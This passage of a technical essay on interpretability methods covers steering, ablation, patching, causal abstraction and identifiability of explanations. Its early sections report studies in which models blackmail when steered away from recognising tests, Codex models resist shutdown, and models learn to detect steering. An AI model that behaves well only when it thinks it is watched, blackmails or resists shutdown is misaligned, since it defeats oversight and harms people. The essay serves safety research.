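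The intervention caused the rise of 8 percentage points, but it is less certain that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests. The Google DeepMind researchers mention that the vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment and induced the bad behaviour directly, as the two units above illustrate. They doubt that this happened, but think it is important to check. They also report that many vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, yet did not lead it to blackmail anyone. So researchers should not pick the vector that produces the most misbehaviour, since this would favour vectors that cause misbehaviour directly.

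One check is to steer with a vector that has nothing to do with tests. In 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute did this with GLM-5, a model whose parameters are public. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary by Smith, describes the result. The researchers made one control vector from a pair of sentences, one about placing a book on the bottom shelf and the other about placing it on the top shelf. This vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector made from descriptions of testing and real use. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it often said that it was in a test and did not blackmail anyone.

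At least three explanations could account for more misbehaviour under steering, and they differ in what they predict for other experiments.

| Experiment | The vector suppresses recognition of tests | The vector promotes misbehaviour directly | Any push of this size disrupts good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer on a test the model recognises | More misbehaviour | More misbehaviour | More misbehaviour |
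| Steer on a prompt the model takes to be real | No change | More misbehaviour | More misbehaviour |
| Use an unrelated vector on a recognised test | No change | No change | More misbehaviour |

The Sonnet 4.5 result belongs in the first row and fits all three explanations. The GLM-5 result belongs in the last row and seems to favour the third, though the books may not have been a neutral control. The vector changed how often the model mentioned being tested, so it may also have affected whether the model recognised the test. The institute's team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably uncovered real differences in behaviour under testing, but wanted more evidence.

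Researchers can also test steering on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels, to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering made the model leave them out during evaluations too. Type hints have nothing to do with misalignment, so a vector that promotes bad behaviour can't easily explain this result. This is good evidence that steering can suppress awareness of tests, but it does not establish that the 8 percent for Sonnet 4.5 is right. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that changing test awareness affected safety-related behaviour differently in different models.

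Models may be able to learn to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* reports that researchers trained models to detect when someone had added a vector to their activations, but the trained models were more susceptible to steering than the originals.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If prediction and control are what matter, one might expect the place where a network stores something to be the place to change it. Meng and colleagues relied on this idea in 2022. They used activation patching, which they called causal tracing, to look for where GPT models store facts such as the city in which a landmark stands. In the corrupted run, they added noise to the activations for the landmark's name, which stopped the model from giving the right answer. Patching certain middle layers restored the answer, so they edited the parameters there to give the model a new "fact".

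A year later Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They edited different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing results for the same fact. When the goal was to replace an old fact with a new one, the tracing results did not help identify the best layer to edit. In one variant of the task, the tracing results had some value for predicting success, but which layer was edited predicted it far better.

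A small network shows how this can happen:

p = 3x

q = 0·x

y = p + q

With x = 1 the output is 3, and all of it comes from p. Ablating p lowers the output to 0, while ablating q doesn't change it. Suppose we want the output to be 5. We can change the 3 in the first equation to 5, or the 0 in the second to 2. Both edits work equally well for every input, even though q contributed nothing before.

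For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence about where a behaviour came from. Wang and Veitch made this point in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They searched for the best possible edit at a given set of locations and found that, even when the locations were chosen at random, it could be as effective as adjusting the whole model.

Knowledge of mechanisms can still improve an edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which components to edit. Editing the components that look up facts about a subject worked better than editing components chosen mainly by their effect on the output. The edits held up better when the question format changed, and further training was less able to restore the old knowledge. These results give a pragmatist a reason to study mechanisms, at least when an edit has to last.

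### Whether success on a proxy carries over

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They mention edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes on sparse features that fail on new kinds of data. The original tests were too narrow to reveal these failures.

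Controlling a proxy can fail to improve the outcome it predicts. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a sign of a higher risk of death. Although the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more patients died on two of them than on a placebo.

The pragmatists know of this danger. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that a lie detector that only catches explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise continuing to look for ways a proxy might differ from the goal, and testing on different data. Pragmatists could also reply to Joshi and colleagues that researchers don't need to rule out every rival explanation. If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation that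 matters, a pragmatist has no reason to choose between them.

Joshi and colleagues accept part of this, since they say that different tasks need different degrees of certainty about a network's variables. To sort activations into two classes, a researcher can use any linear remixing of the variables that loses no information, because a straight boundary will still separate the classes. Steering may only require finding the group of dimensions that carries several related concepts, without separating those concepts. They think that only editing individual pieces of knowledge requires separating every variable.

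The disagreement is harder to settle when nobody can test whether the real goal has been met, as with AI systems that do not exist yet. People who pursue what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability think that partial understanding cannot guarantee the safety of such systems, because it cannot rule out hidden failures. But they admit that current tools are far from providing complete understanding. Joshi and colleagues ask only that researchers state the assumptions under which a result should carry over, so that they know what to check and what kind of failure to expect. This seems reasonable, and a pragmatist can do it without claiming to have found the one true mechanism. For Sonnet 4.5, it would mean running the experiments in the last two rows of the table before using the 8 percent figure to predict how the model behaves outside tests.

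An intervention that always works in one model may not work in another. After the Gemini experiment, Palisade, a research group that studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt gave shutdown absolute precedence. The Google DeepMind researchers guessed that models trained mainly for programming might treat the shutdown script as another puzzle to solve, but they could not test this because the models were closed.

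## Whether an intervention shows what the network ordinarily does

Someone who wants to explain a network's ordinary behaviour, and not just control it, has to ask whether an intervention puts it in a state that no input would produce. Take a network with two units that always agree:

a = x

b = x

y = a + 10·relu(a − b)

On every input a equals b, so the relu term is 0 and y equals x. Setting b to 0 when x is 1 raises y from 1 to 11, so b is a cause of y by Woodward's definition. But this doesn't help explain why the output differs from one input to another, because the relu term that produces the increase is 0 on every input without the intervention.

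Statisticians would call this a failure of positivity. The same problem arises when every highly motivated person enrols in a job-training programme, leaving no one like them outside it for comparison. An economist can only extrapolate to the missing case, whereas the network researcher can set a = 1 and b = 0 and measure the result exactly. She still has to decide whether a case that never arises is relevant to her question.

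An intervention may also change other variables along with its target, as the steering vector in the previous section changed two units. Philosophers of science call such an intervention fat-handed. Ablation has a subtler version of this fault. Setting b to 0 removes the information b carried about the input, but it also inserts a value that conflicts with the value of a.

### Treatments without a definite effect

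Epidemiologists have argued for years about treatments that are too vague to have a definite effect. In *Does water kill?*, Hernán (2016) examines consistency as one of the conditions for interpreting a number as a causal effect. Hernán doesn't consider "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" a good scientific question. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* points out that "had there been no obesity" doesn't specify whether people would have lost weight from the waist or the hips, which probably matters for heart disease.

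Others find this too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that states such as high blood pressure, or carrying a BRCA1 gene, could then no longer count as causes. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* defends the view behind structural causal models, that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, and manipulating it is just a convenient way to find out whether they do. Replying to several critics, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) ask what makes an intervention well defined.

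Researchers can see from a network's equations that a component has an effect. But the phrase "without this component" is vague, because the later equations still require a number in place of the component's activation, and the researcher has to choose it. Each choice is a different treatment, much as exercise and liposuction are different treatments for obesity.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

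The usual choices can disagree completely about a unit whose activation never changes. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and the network is

a = x

c = 5

y = a + c

| Ablation | Replacement | What stays as usual | Average change in y when ablating a | Average change in y when ablating c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing about the unit | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | The unit's average over the inputs | Its average | 0.67 | 0 |
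| Resampled | Its value on a randomly chosen input | Its possible values and how often each occurs | 0.89 | 0 |

Under zero ablation, c looks like the most important unit in the network, while under mean and resampled ablation it looks idle. All three results are correct. Zero ablation measures everything a unit supplies, including the 5 that c adds to every output. Mean and resampled ablation leave that 5 in place and measure only the part of the unit's contribution that varies with the input. A researcher studying how the network distinguishes inputs can therefore ignore c, but an engineer who deletes c to save memory has to add the 5 back somewhere else.

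Mueller notes that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless 0 is the unit's default value, as it is for the features of a sparse autoencoder. If a unit's value always lies between 4 and 6, zero is far outside its usual range. Replacing a unit's value with its mean can cause the same problem. If a unit is −1 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones, its mean may be 0, which no noun produces. Resampling avoids this because the replacement always comes from a real run, but it can still create impossible combinations of values. In the network whose units a and b always have the same value, copying b from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 3 raises y from 3 to 23, although both values of b are ordinary.

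Researchers can reduce such conflicts by taking the replacement from a closely matched input, a method usually called counterfactual ablation. For the prompt "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", the matched prompt has a starting year ending in 01, which makes all the possible completions equally valid. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that every task needs its own way of matching inputs, and that good matches may not exist for more general behaviour. The matched input also shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement may still carry useful information about the original.

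### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose a standard that requires no matching. They think a researcher who ablates a component wants to know how well the network could have done without that component's information about the input. An ablation can do damage by deleting this information, but it may also do damage by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. The replacement value might make the network treat the input as a different one, or put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

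To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, ordinary output)

L measures how far apart two outputs are, and the average is over the task's inputs. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is an average of theirs, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

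Suppose a unit is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, and the network answers "yes" whenever the unit is above 0.5. The mean is 1, so under mean ablation the network always answers "yes", which changes its answer on 90 percent of inputs. Resampling changes the answer 18 percent of the time. Setting the unit to the best constant, which is any value below 0.5, changes the answer on 10 percent of inputs, and this is the only figure that reflects the lost information alone.

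To find the constant for optimal ablation in a large network, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it step by step, with the kind of procedure used to train networks. They tried this on the smallest GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 percent as much as mean ablation and 18 percent as much as resampling. By their reasoning, the rest of the damage under the older methods came from spoofing, so most of what those methods measured in this task would be the effect of the inserted value.

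They also repeated Meng and colleagues' search for stored facts, which had relied on adding noise to a landmark's name. In a larger GPT-2, replacing the name with an optimal constant identified the important layers more clearly. Restoring one group of five attention layers recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability of the right answer, while no such group recovered more than 20.2 percent with noise. Most layers that seemed to matter slightly under noise had little effect when the constant was used.

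Optimal ablation answers Li and Janson's question well, but it doesn't guarantee that the network stays in an ordinary state. The constant can be a value the component doesn't normally take, and Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain. The method also treats the unit c above as idle, because the best constant for it is 5. When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, they fit many constants at once to the same task. These constants can't carry information about a particular input, but they might help set up the rest of the network for the task in a way that ordinary runs do not.

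### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching uses values from real runs, so one might expect it to be safer than inserting a constant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can also create a route that the network doesn't ordinarily use. Here is a slight variant of their example:

h1 = x

h2 = x

h3 = 0

y = h1 + h3

The unit h1 carries the input to the output. The unit h2 also carries the input, but nothing later in the network uses it, so Makelov and colleagues would call h2 disconnected. They would call h3 dormant, because it could affect the output but its value never changes.

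Let the base run have x = 0, with activations (0, 0, 0), and the source run x = 1, with activations (1, 1, 0). Now patch along the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2, which blends h2 and h3. The amount along this direction is 0 in the base and 1/√2 in the source. Adding the difference to the base gives

(0, 0, 0) + (1/√2) · (0, 1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0.5, 0.5)

and the output moves from 0 to 0.5.

| Copied from the source | Activations | Output |
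|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| h1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| h2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| h3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Both h2 and h3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Copying h2 and h3 in full does not change the output, but copying one direction within them does. The one-direction patch works because h2 differs between the two runs and h3 can affect the output, although neither unit has both properties. In Makelov and colleagues' version, the dormant unit has a weight of 2, which makes the patch's effect as large as that of patching the unit that carries the input.

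Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the smallest GPT-2, on sentences like Li and Janson's. Earlier research had suggested that some attention heads record which of the two names comes first, and that later heads use this record to pick the right name. An MLP layer between these two groups of heads, a block of 3,072 units, seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look in this layer for a direction that encodes the order of the names. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where a 100 percent reduction would leave no preference between the two names.

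| What they patched | In the MLP layer | In the main stream of activations after it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of the direction treated as connected | 14% | 128% |

The parameters that follow the MLP layer turn its 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. The direction found by the search depended heavily on such changes. For a direction in the main stream, which all later layers read, Makelov and colleagues counted as connected the part that the name-picking heads read, and removing the rest made little difference. When they replaced the MLP layer's parameters with random numbers, they found a direction there with a stronger effect, so an effective direction is little evidence that training put anything there.

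This also suggests why, in the study by Hase and colleagues, tracing a fact to a layer did not help choose where to edit it. Makelov and colleagues showed that in the middle layers of a larger GPT-2, Meng and colleagues' edits are close to interventions along a single direction. The edits lost almost all of their success without the disconnected part of that direction. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

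### Illusion or discovery

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as part of how the network represents things, and think a good method should find them. The inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and nothing prevents those activations from varying in ways that later layers ignore.

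Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion fails on the most obvious case. The test is to keep only the connected part of a direction and see whether the effect shrinks. In the network above, the connected part of h1's own direction, (1, 0, 0), is (0.5, 0, 0.5), because h1 and h3 affect the output equally. Patching along this part moves the output only to 0.5, half as far as patching h1. In Makelov and colleagues' version, they calculate that only a fifth of the effect remains.

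This objection seems to depend on Wu and colleagues leaving the connected part shorter than the original direction, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a length of 1. When the connected part is rescaled to that length, it moves the output all the way to 1, so h1 passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but it restores the full effect in their example too. However, the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 would also pass the rescaled test. With a single output number, every direction that affects the output has the same connected part after rescaling, so this small network can't show whether the test is any good.

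Their point about describing the network in more than one way is harder to answer. Replace h2 and h3 with

p = (h2 + h3)/√2

q = (h2 − h3)/√2

The output is then h1 + p/√2 − q/√2. In an ordinary run with x = 1, p adds 0.5 and q subtracts 0.5. On this description, p carries the input and affects the output on every run, so it isn't part of a dormant pathway. q cancels p's effect except when the patch changes p without changing q. The two descriptions have the same equations and predict the same result for every experiment, so no intervention can favour one over the other.

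The two sides disagree about whether such a cancelling pair is part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, but they think it unlikely that strong contributions would cancel almost exactly in every MLP layer between two communicating heads, as their results would require. They also treat layers and heads as sensible boundaries, because these parts seem to have different functions. Wu and colleagues see no reason to prefer one set of coordinates, and expect a complex network to have several correct simple models.

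Makelov and colleagues seem to have the better argument about what the network ordinarily does. Because p and q cancel on every input, an account of ordinary operation can omit both without losing anything. Wu and colleagues are right, though, that the patch shows what the network would do if p and q did not cancel.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they read as a failure to find any structure. A 50 percent drop in preference, measured in log odds, can be trivial, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's preference in this task was strong, about 33 to 1 on average, and a 47 percent drop would leave it at about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which found directions that make a model swap one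 landmark's city for another's. Each search used a single pair of facts, with no others to test the direction on, so it may have found only a way to produce that one answer.

Both groups found information about the order of the names in the main stream after the same layer, but almost none in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the main stream for this reason, and checking a direction by more than its effect on the answer.

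### How often interventions leave the ordinary range

Wu and colleagues wrote that interchange interventions stay within the activations that inputs produce. This is false for patches along a direction in the small network, where such a patch can give (0, 0.5, 0.5), which no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions commonly produce activations that inputs do not.

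Grant and colleagues argue partly from geometry. Suppose the ordinary activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first unit's value from (1, 0) and the second unit's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that some of the possible swaps will leave the ordinary range unless that range is a box with its sides along the axes.

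They then tested three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from ordinary ones more than ordinary ones differed from each other. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that earlier findings were wrong, because some of these differences are harmless. If a change has no effect on later layers, or if those layers depend only on whether a quantity is positive, an unusual value needn't affect a claim about what those layers do.

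A departure does harm when it produces the expected answer by an unexpected route. In one of their examples, four activations feed three units:

u1 = relu(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

u2 = relu(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = relu(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three is above 0, and "B" otherwise. The members of class A have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the members of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). A researcher might add this difference to the activations of a member of B to see whether the network then answers "A".

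| Activations | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), ordinary A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), ordinary A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), ordinary B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| The same B after adding the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The intervention succeeds, but only through u3, which is 0 on every ordinary input. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly think she had found how the network recognises class A.

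Such a change can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third possible output, "C", that depends partly on a context value. At a context value of 0.5, the changed network still outputs "A", as intended. At 0.9 it outputs "C", which never happens at that value in an ordinary run. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the activations under an intervention are from ordinary ones, and testing the intervention in several contexts.

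To address this, they add a penalty to the search for directions. For each swap, they average ordinary activations that already have the values the swap is meant to produce, and penalise the changed activations for their distance from this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the changed activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In tests on artificial data, searching with a version of the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and found directions that worked better on classes left out of the search.

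The penalty is useful but does not fully solve the problem. Grant and colleagues say that it acts on harmless and harmful departures alike, that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell which departures are harmful. The average is also an imperfect target. In the example above, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). No input produces this state, and the network answers "B" because all three units are 0.

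### Edited and resampled reasoning

The same issue arises when researchers intervene on text that a model has written. Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To find out whether a step affects the answer, a researcher can delete or rewrite that step and let the model continue. But the edited text may be something the model would never have written.

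Researchers can try to make their edits resemble the surrounding text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses another language model to continue the reasoning with a plausible but wrong step in the same style. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, prefer resampling. They have the model itself write many continuations from the same point and select those with the property they want to study, so every text they use is one the model could have produced.

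In decision-making tasks, edits from outside had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. Macar and colleagues also found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether models resorted to blackmail. Deleting a step raises a further problem, because the model may write it again, much as later layers can make up for an ablated one.

Selecting a resampled continuation because it mentions self-preservation can change several things at once, since it may also differ from the others in tone, length or what it says about the victim. If the model almost never writes a certain kind of sentence at that point, there will be too few continuations to select from. The researcher can write the sentence herself, but then she is testing the model on text it would hardly ever produce.

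## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

Scientists often have several causal graphs that fit their observations equally well. Suppose people who exercise more also sleep better, but the link disappears among people in the same mood. Exercise might improve mood, which then improves sleep. Sleep might improve mood, which then leads people to exercise more. Or mood might affect both. An experiment that changed people's mood would distinguish these graphs, because it would affect only sleep under the first, only exercise under the second, and both under the third.

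A researcher studying a trained network knows its causal graph from the start and can run any experiment on it. But she is looking for an explanation simpler than the graph, and several may fit all her results. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. People disagree about whether explanations of networks are identifiable, and about how much it matters if they are not.

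### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one. They trained one network, with two layers of three units between input and output, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network needs intermediate results, such as "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs are not both 1". An explanation had to identify these results and the units that hold them.

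They searched in two directions. In the first, they ran every possible part of the network as if it were a complete network, and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer for every input. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, a function of zeros and ones such as AND or OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of about 45,500.

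In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for units that could hold their intermediate results. They tested each placement of these results with interchange interventions. They found 159 placements, including some for each algorithm, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, not counting any that a broader placement already contained.

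Another XOR network helps explain how the numbers get so large. One of its circuits has five units and 24 readings. A unit in the second layer has three activation levels, so the line between 0 and 1 can go in two places.

| Inputs | Activation of the unit | Reading with the line at 0.777 | Reading with the line at 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Below 0.777 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | Between the two lines | 1 | 0 |
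| One of each | Above 0.987 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower line, the unit is 1 unless both inputs are 1. With the higher line, it is 1 exactly when the inputs differ, so the network has computed XOR by this point.

More readings are possible because some combinations of unit values never occur. With the lower line, the other unit in the second layer can be read as "the inputs are equal". The last unit could then be "not equal", or it could be "not equal, and not both 1". The outputs of these two gates differ only if both second-layer units are 0, which would mean that the inputs differ and are also both 1. No input can produce this, and the search for readings used only activations from ordinary runs. A researcher could force both units to low values, but she would then be studying a state the network never enters by itself.

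Not all of these explanations conflict. For the same network, four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed the interchange tests, with 12 placements between them. But exchanging 0 and 1 in the intermediate results turns the first formula into the second and the third into the fourth, and the same units still hold the same information. That leaves two algorithms and six placements. One algorithm is the other with a redundant check that at least one input is 1.

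The 85 circuits need not conflict either. Each is a set of units that can produce the right answers alone, and a network can contain many such sets. In the earlier network, whose output is the larger of two equal units, either unit is enough. The circuits would conflict only if someone called one of them *the* circuit and concluded that the rest of the network does nothing. Méloux and colleagues quote several papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task, which suggests that researchers often assume there is only one.

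### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two units in each hidden layer, Méloux and colleagues found a median of 38 explanations when they started from circuits and 8 when they started from algorithms. With five units, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. The figures for circuits are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

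Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but increased the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training for longer slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

Networks that had to compute more gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, up to four gates. Beyond four, there was no clear trend. A network with more to do has fewer spare units, so this result gives some hope of narrowing down the explanations for language models, which handle a huge range of tasks. But language models are also far larger, and networks with more units had more explanations.

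Nobody can count the explanations of a large network in this way, but Méloux and colleagues tested one network somewhat larger than their others, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They separated its last few layers, which had only three units each, and found 3,209 circuits in them. Any circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits if its earlier layers have any. Méloux and colleagues accept that problems in toy networks may not carry over to language models, but think anyone who expects them to disappear should show why.

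Studies of language models so far suggest that multiple explanations do not disappear. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters had different circuits for the same task when the researchers changed the statistics of the input texts. However, the circuits were interchangeable in function, so a researcher who had found one of them would not have been badly wrong about the others.

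*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a careful analyst could defend either way and found, less reassuringly, that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Both results can be right, because one study changed the texts and the other changed the method of analysis. Together they suggest that researchers who find two circuits should test whether one can replace the other before deciding how much the difference matters.

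Whether the evidence can single out one explanation may also depend on the question put to the model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons of the kind that researchers report as responsible for a model's answer. It tested every subset of each group, in language models from three families. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

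### A map that can match any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues let a unit stand for a variable only through simple cut-offs. A more flexible alignment map leaves far less to distinguish one explanation from another. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any map is allowed, any network matches any algorithm for its task on every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

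- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has at least one unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

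Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They prove, for example, that a language model with random parameters almost surely represents different inputs differently, if one ignores rounding.

The network that adds three digits shows how the proof works. Suppose the network adds the first two digits and then the third, but we want to "show" that it adds the last two first. We build our map for one layer in three steps:

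1. Give each of the 1,000 inputs its own code number. Describe the layer's state on an input by a pair in which both entries are that code, such as (123, 123) for the digits 1, 2, 3. The first entry is to stand for the sum of the last two digits, which one can work out from the code.
2. For a swap, copy the first entry from the source. With a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 0, 9), this gives the pair (409, 123), which no ordinary run produces.
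3. Work out what our false hypothesis predicts, which is 1 + 0 + 9 = 10. Find a state of the layer from which the network outputs 10, and decree that the pair (409, 123) stands for that state.

We repeat the last step for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs. Units can take any real value, so each pair can have its own state, which makes the map reversible, as the theory requires. Every swap now has the predicted output. The map is a huge lookup table, and we worked out all its answers ourselves. The general proof goes through the layers one at a time and uses the spare unit in each to pass on whatever later layers need.

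Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia language models, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded which of the two names was repeated. A nonlinear map reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size.

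Those models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them. But once a swap mixes two inputs, the map determines what state the later layers receive, and it can produce one that leads to the right name. The result is good evidence that the score alone cannot show that the model learned an algorithm during training.

The maps did not always succeed. In a task about whether pairs of objects are equal, a nonlinear map scored over 80 percent on a random network, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Scores for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects stayed near 50 percent even on a trained network, probably because the map was not flexible enough. A matching map may exist but be hard to find.

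A similar problem arose in philosophy when Hilary Putnam argued, in *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computer program. One only has to label the object's successive states as states of the program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how such triviality arguments led philosophers to stricter accounts of implementation. David Chalmers required that the object have suitable parts, and that the causal relations among them match the program's structure.

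Geiger, Harding and Icard think causal abstraction is the right way to make this requirement precise. It rules out Putnam's naming trick because the program must also match what would happen under interventions. But the lookup table for the three digits meets that condition too, so the map must be restricted in some way. Geiger et al. connect this restriction to what a network's states represent. If a state represents something because of its role in an algorithm, a map that lets us find every algorithm everywhere would also let us find every kind of representation everywhere.

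### What linear maps rule out

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as the rotations used in distributed alignment search. A rotation cannot act as a lookup table, because the same rotation applies to every state. In a layer of 16 units, a rotation has 120 adjustable angles, no matter how many swaps researchers test. Changing an angle to fix one swap changes the outcome of many others, so a false hypothesis will usually fail on at least one swap.

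The experiments on Pythia are consistent with this. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in a language model's activations, and numbers arranged in a spiral. A linear map may miss a variable stored in such a shape, while a flexible map can find anything, and there is no principled way to choose a map in between. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They are inclined to trust the linear results in the Pythia case but admit that they cannot formally justify doing so.

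Even linear maps can pass a false hypothesis. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model that picks the verb by whether the subject is singular or plural, and also has a unit that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. A version of their example with numbers has two units:

n = −1 for a singular subject, 1 for a plural one

g = −2 for a man, 2 for a woman

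The model writes "are" if n is above 0 and "is" otherwise. "The man next to the counter" has the state (−1, −2) and "The woman next to the counter" has the state (−1, 2), so the model writes "is" after both.

The absurd hypothesis that gender determines the verb, so that "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are", can be tested with the direction (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two units. Copying the component along this direction from the woman's sentence into the man's adds (2, 2), which gives (1, 0), and the model writes "are". The reverse swap gives (−3, 0), and the model writes "is". Both results match the hypothesis, although the model does not use gender.

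This resembles the dormant pathway of the previous section, except that h3 was 0 in every ordinary run, whereas n is always active and controls the verb. Checking for components that never vary would therefore not expose the trick. In this small example, swapping between two sentences about women would expose it, because the verb stays "is" when it should become "are" under the hypothesis. With linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, Sutter and colleagues also found parasite features in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

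### Crediting the wrong input

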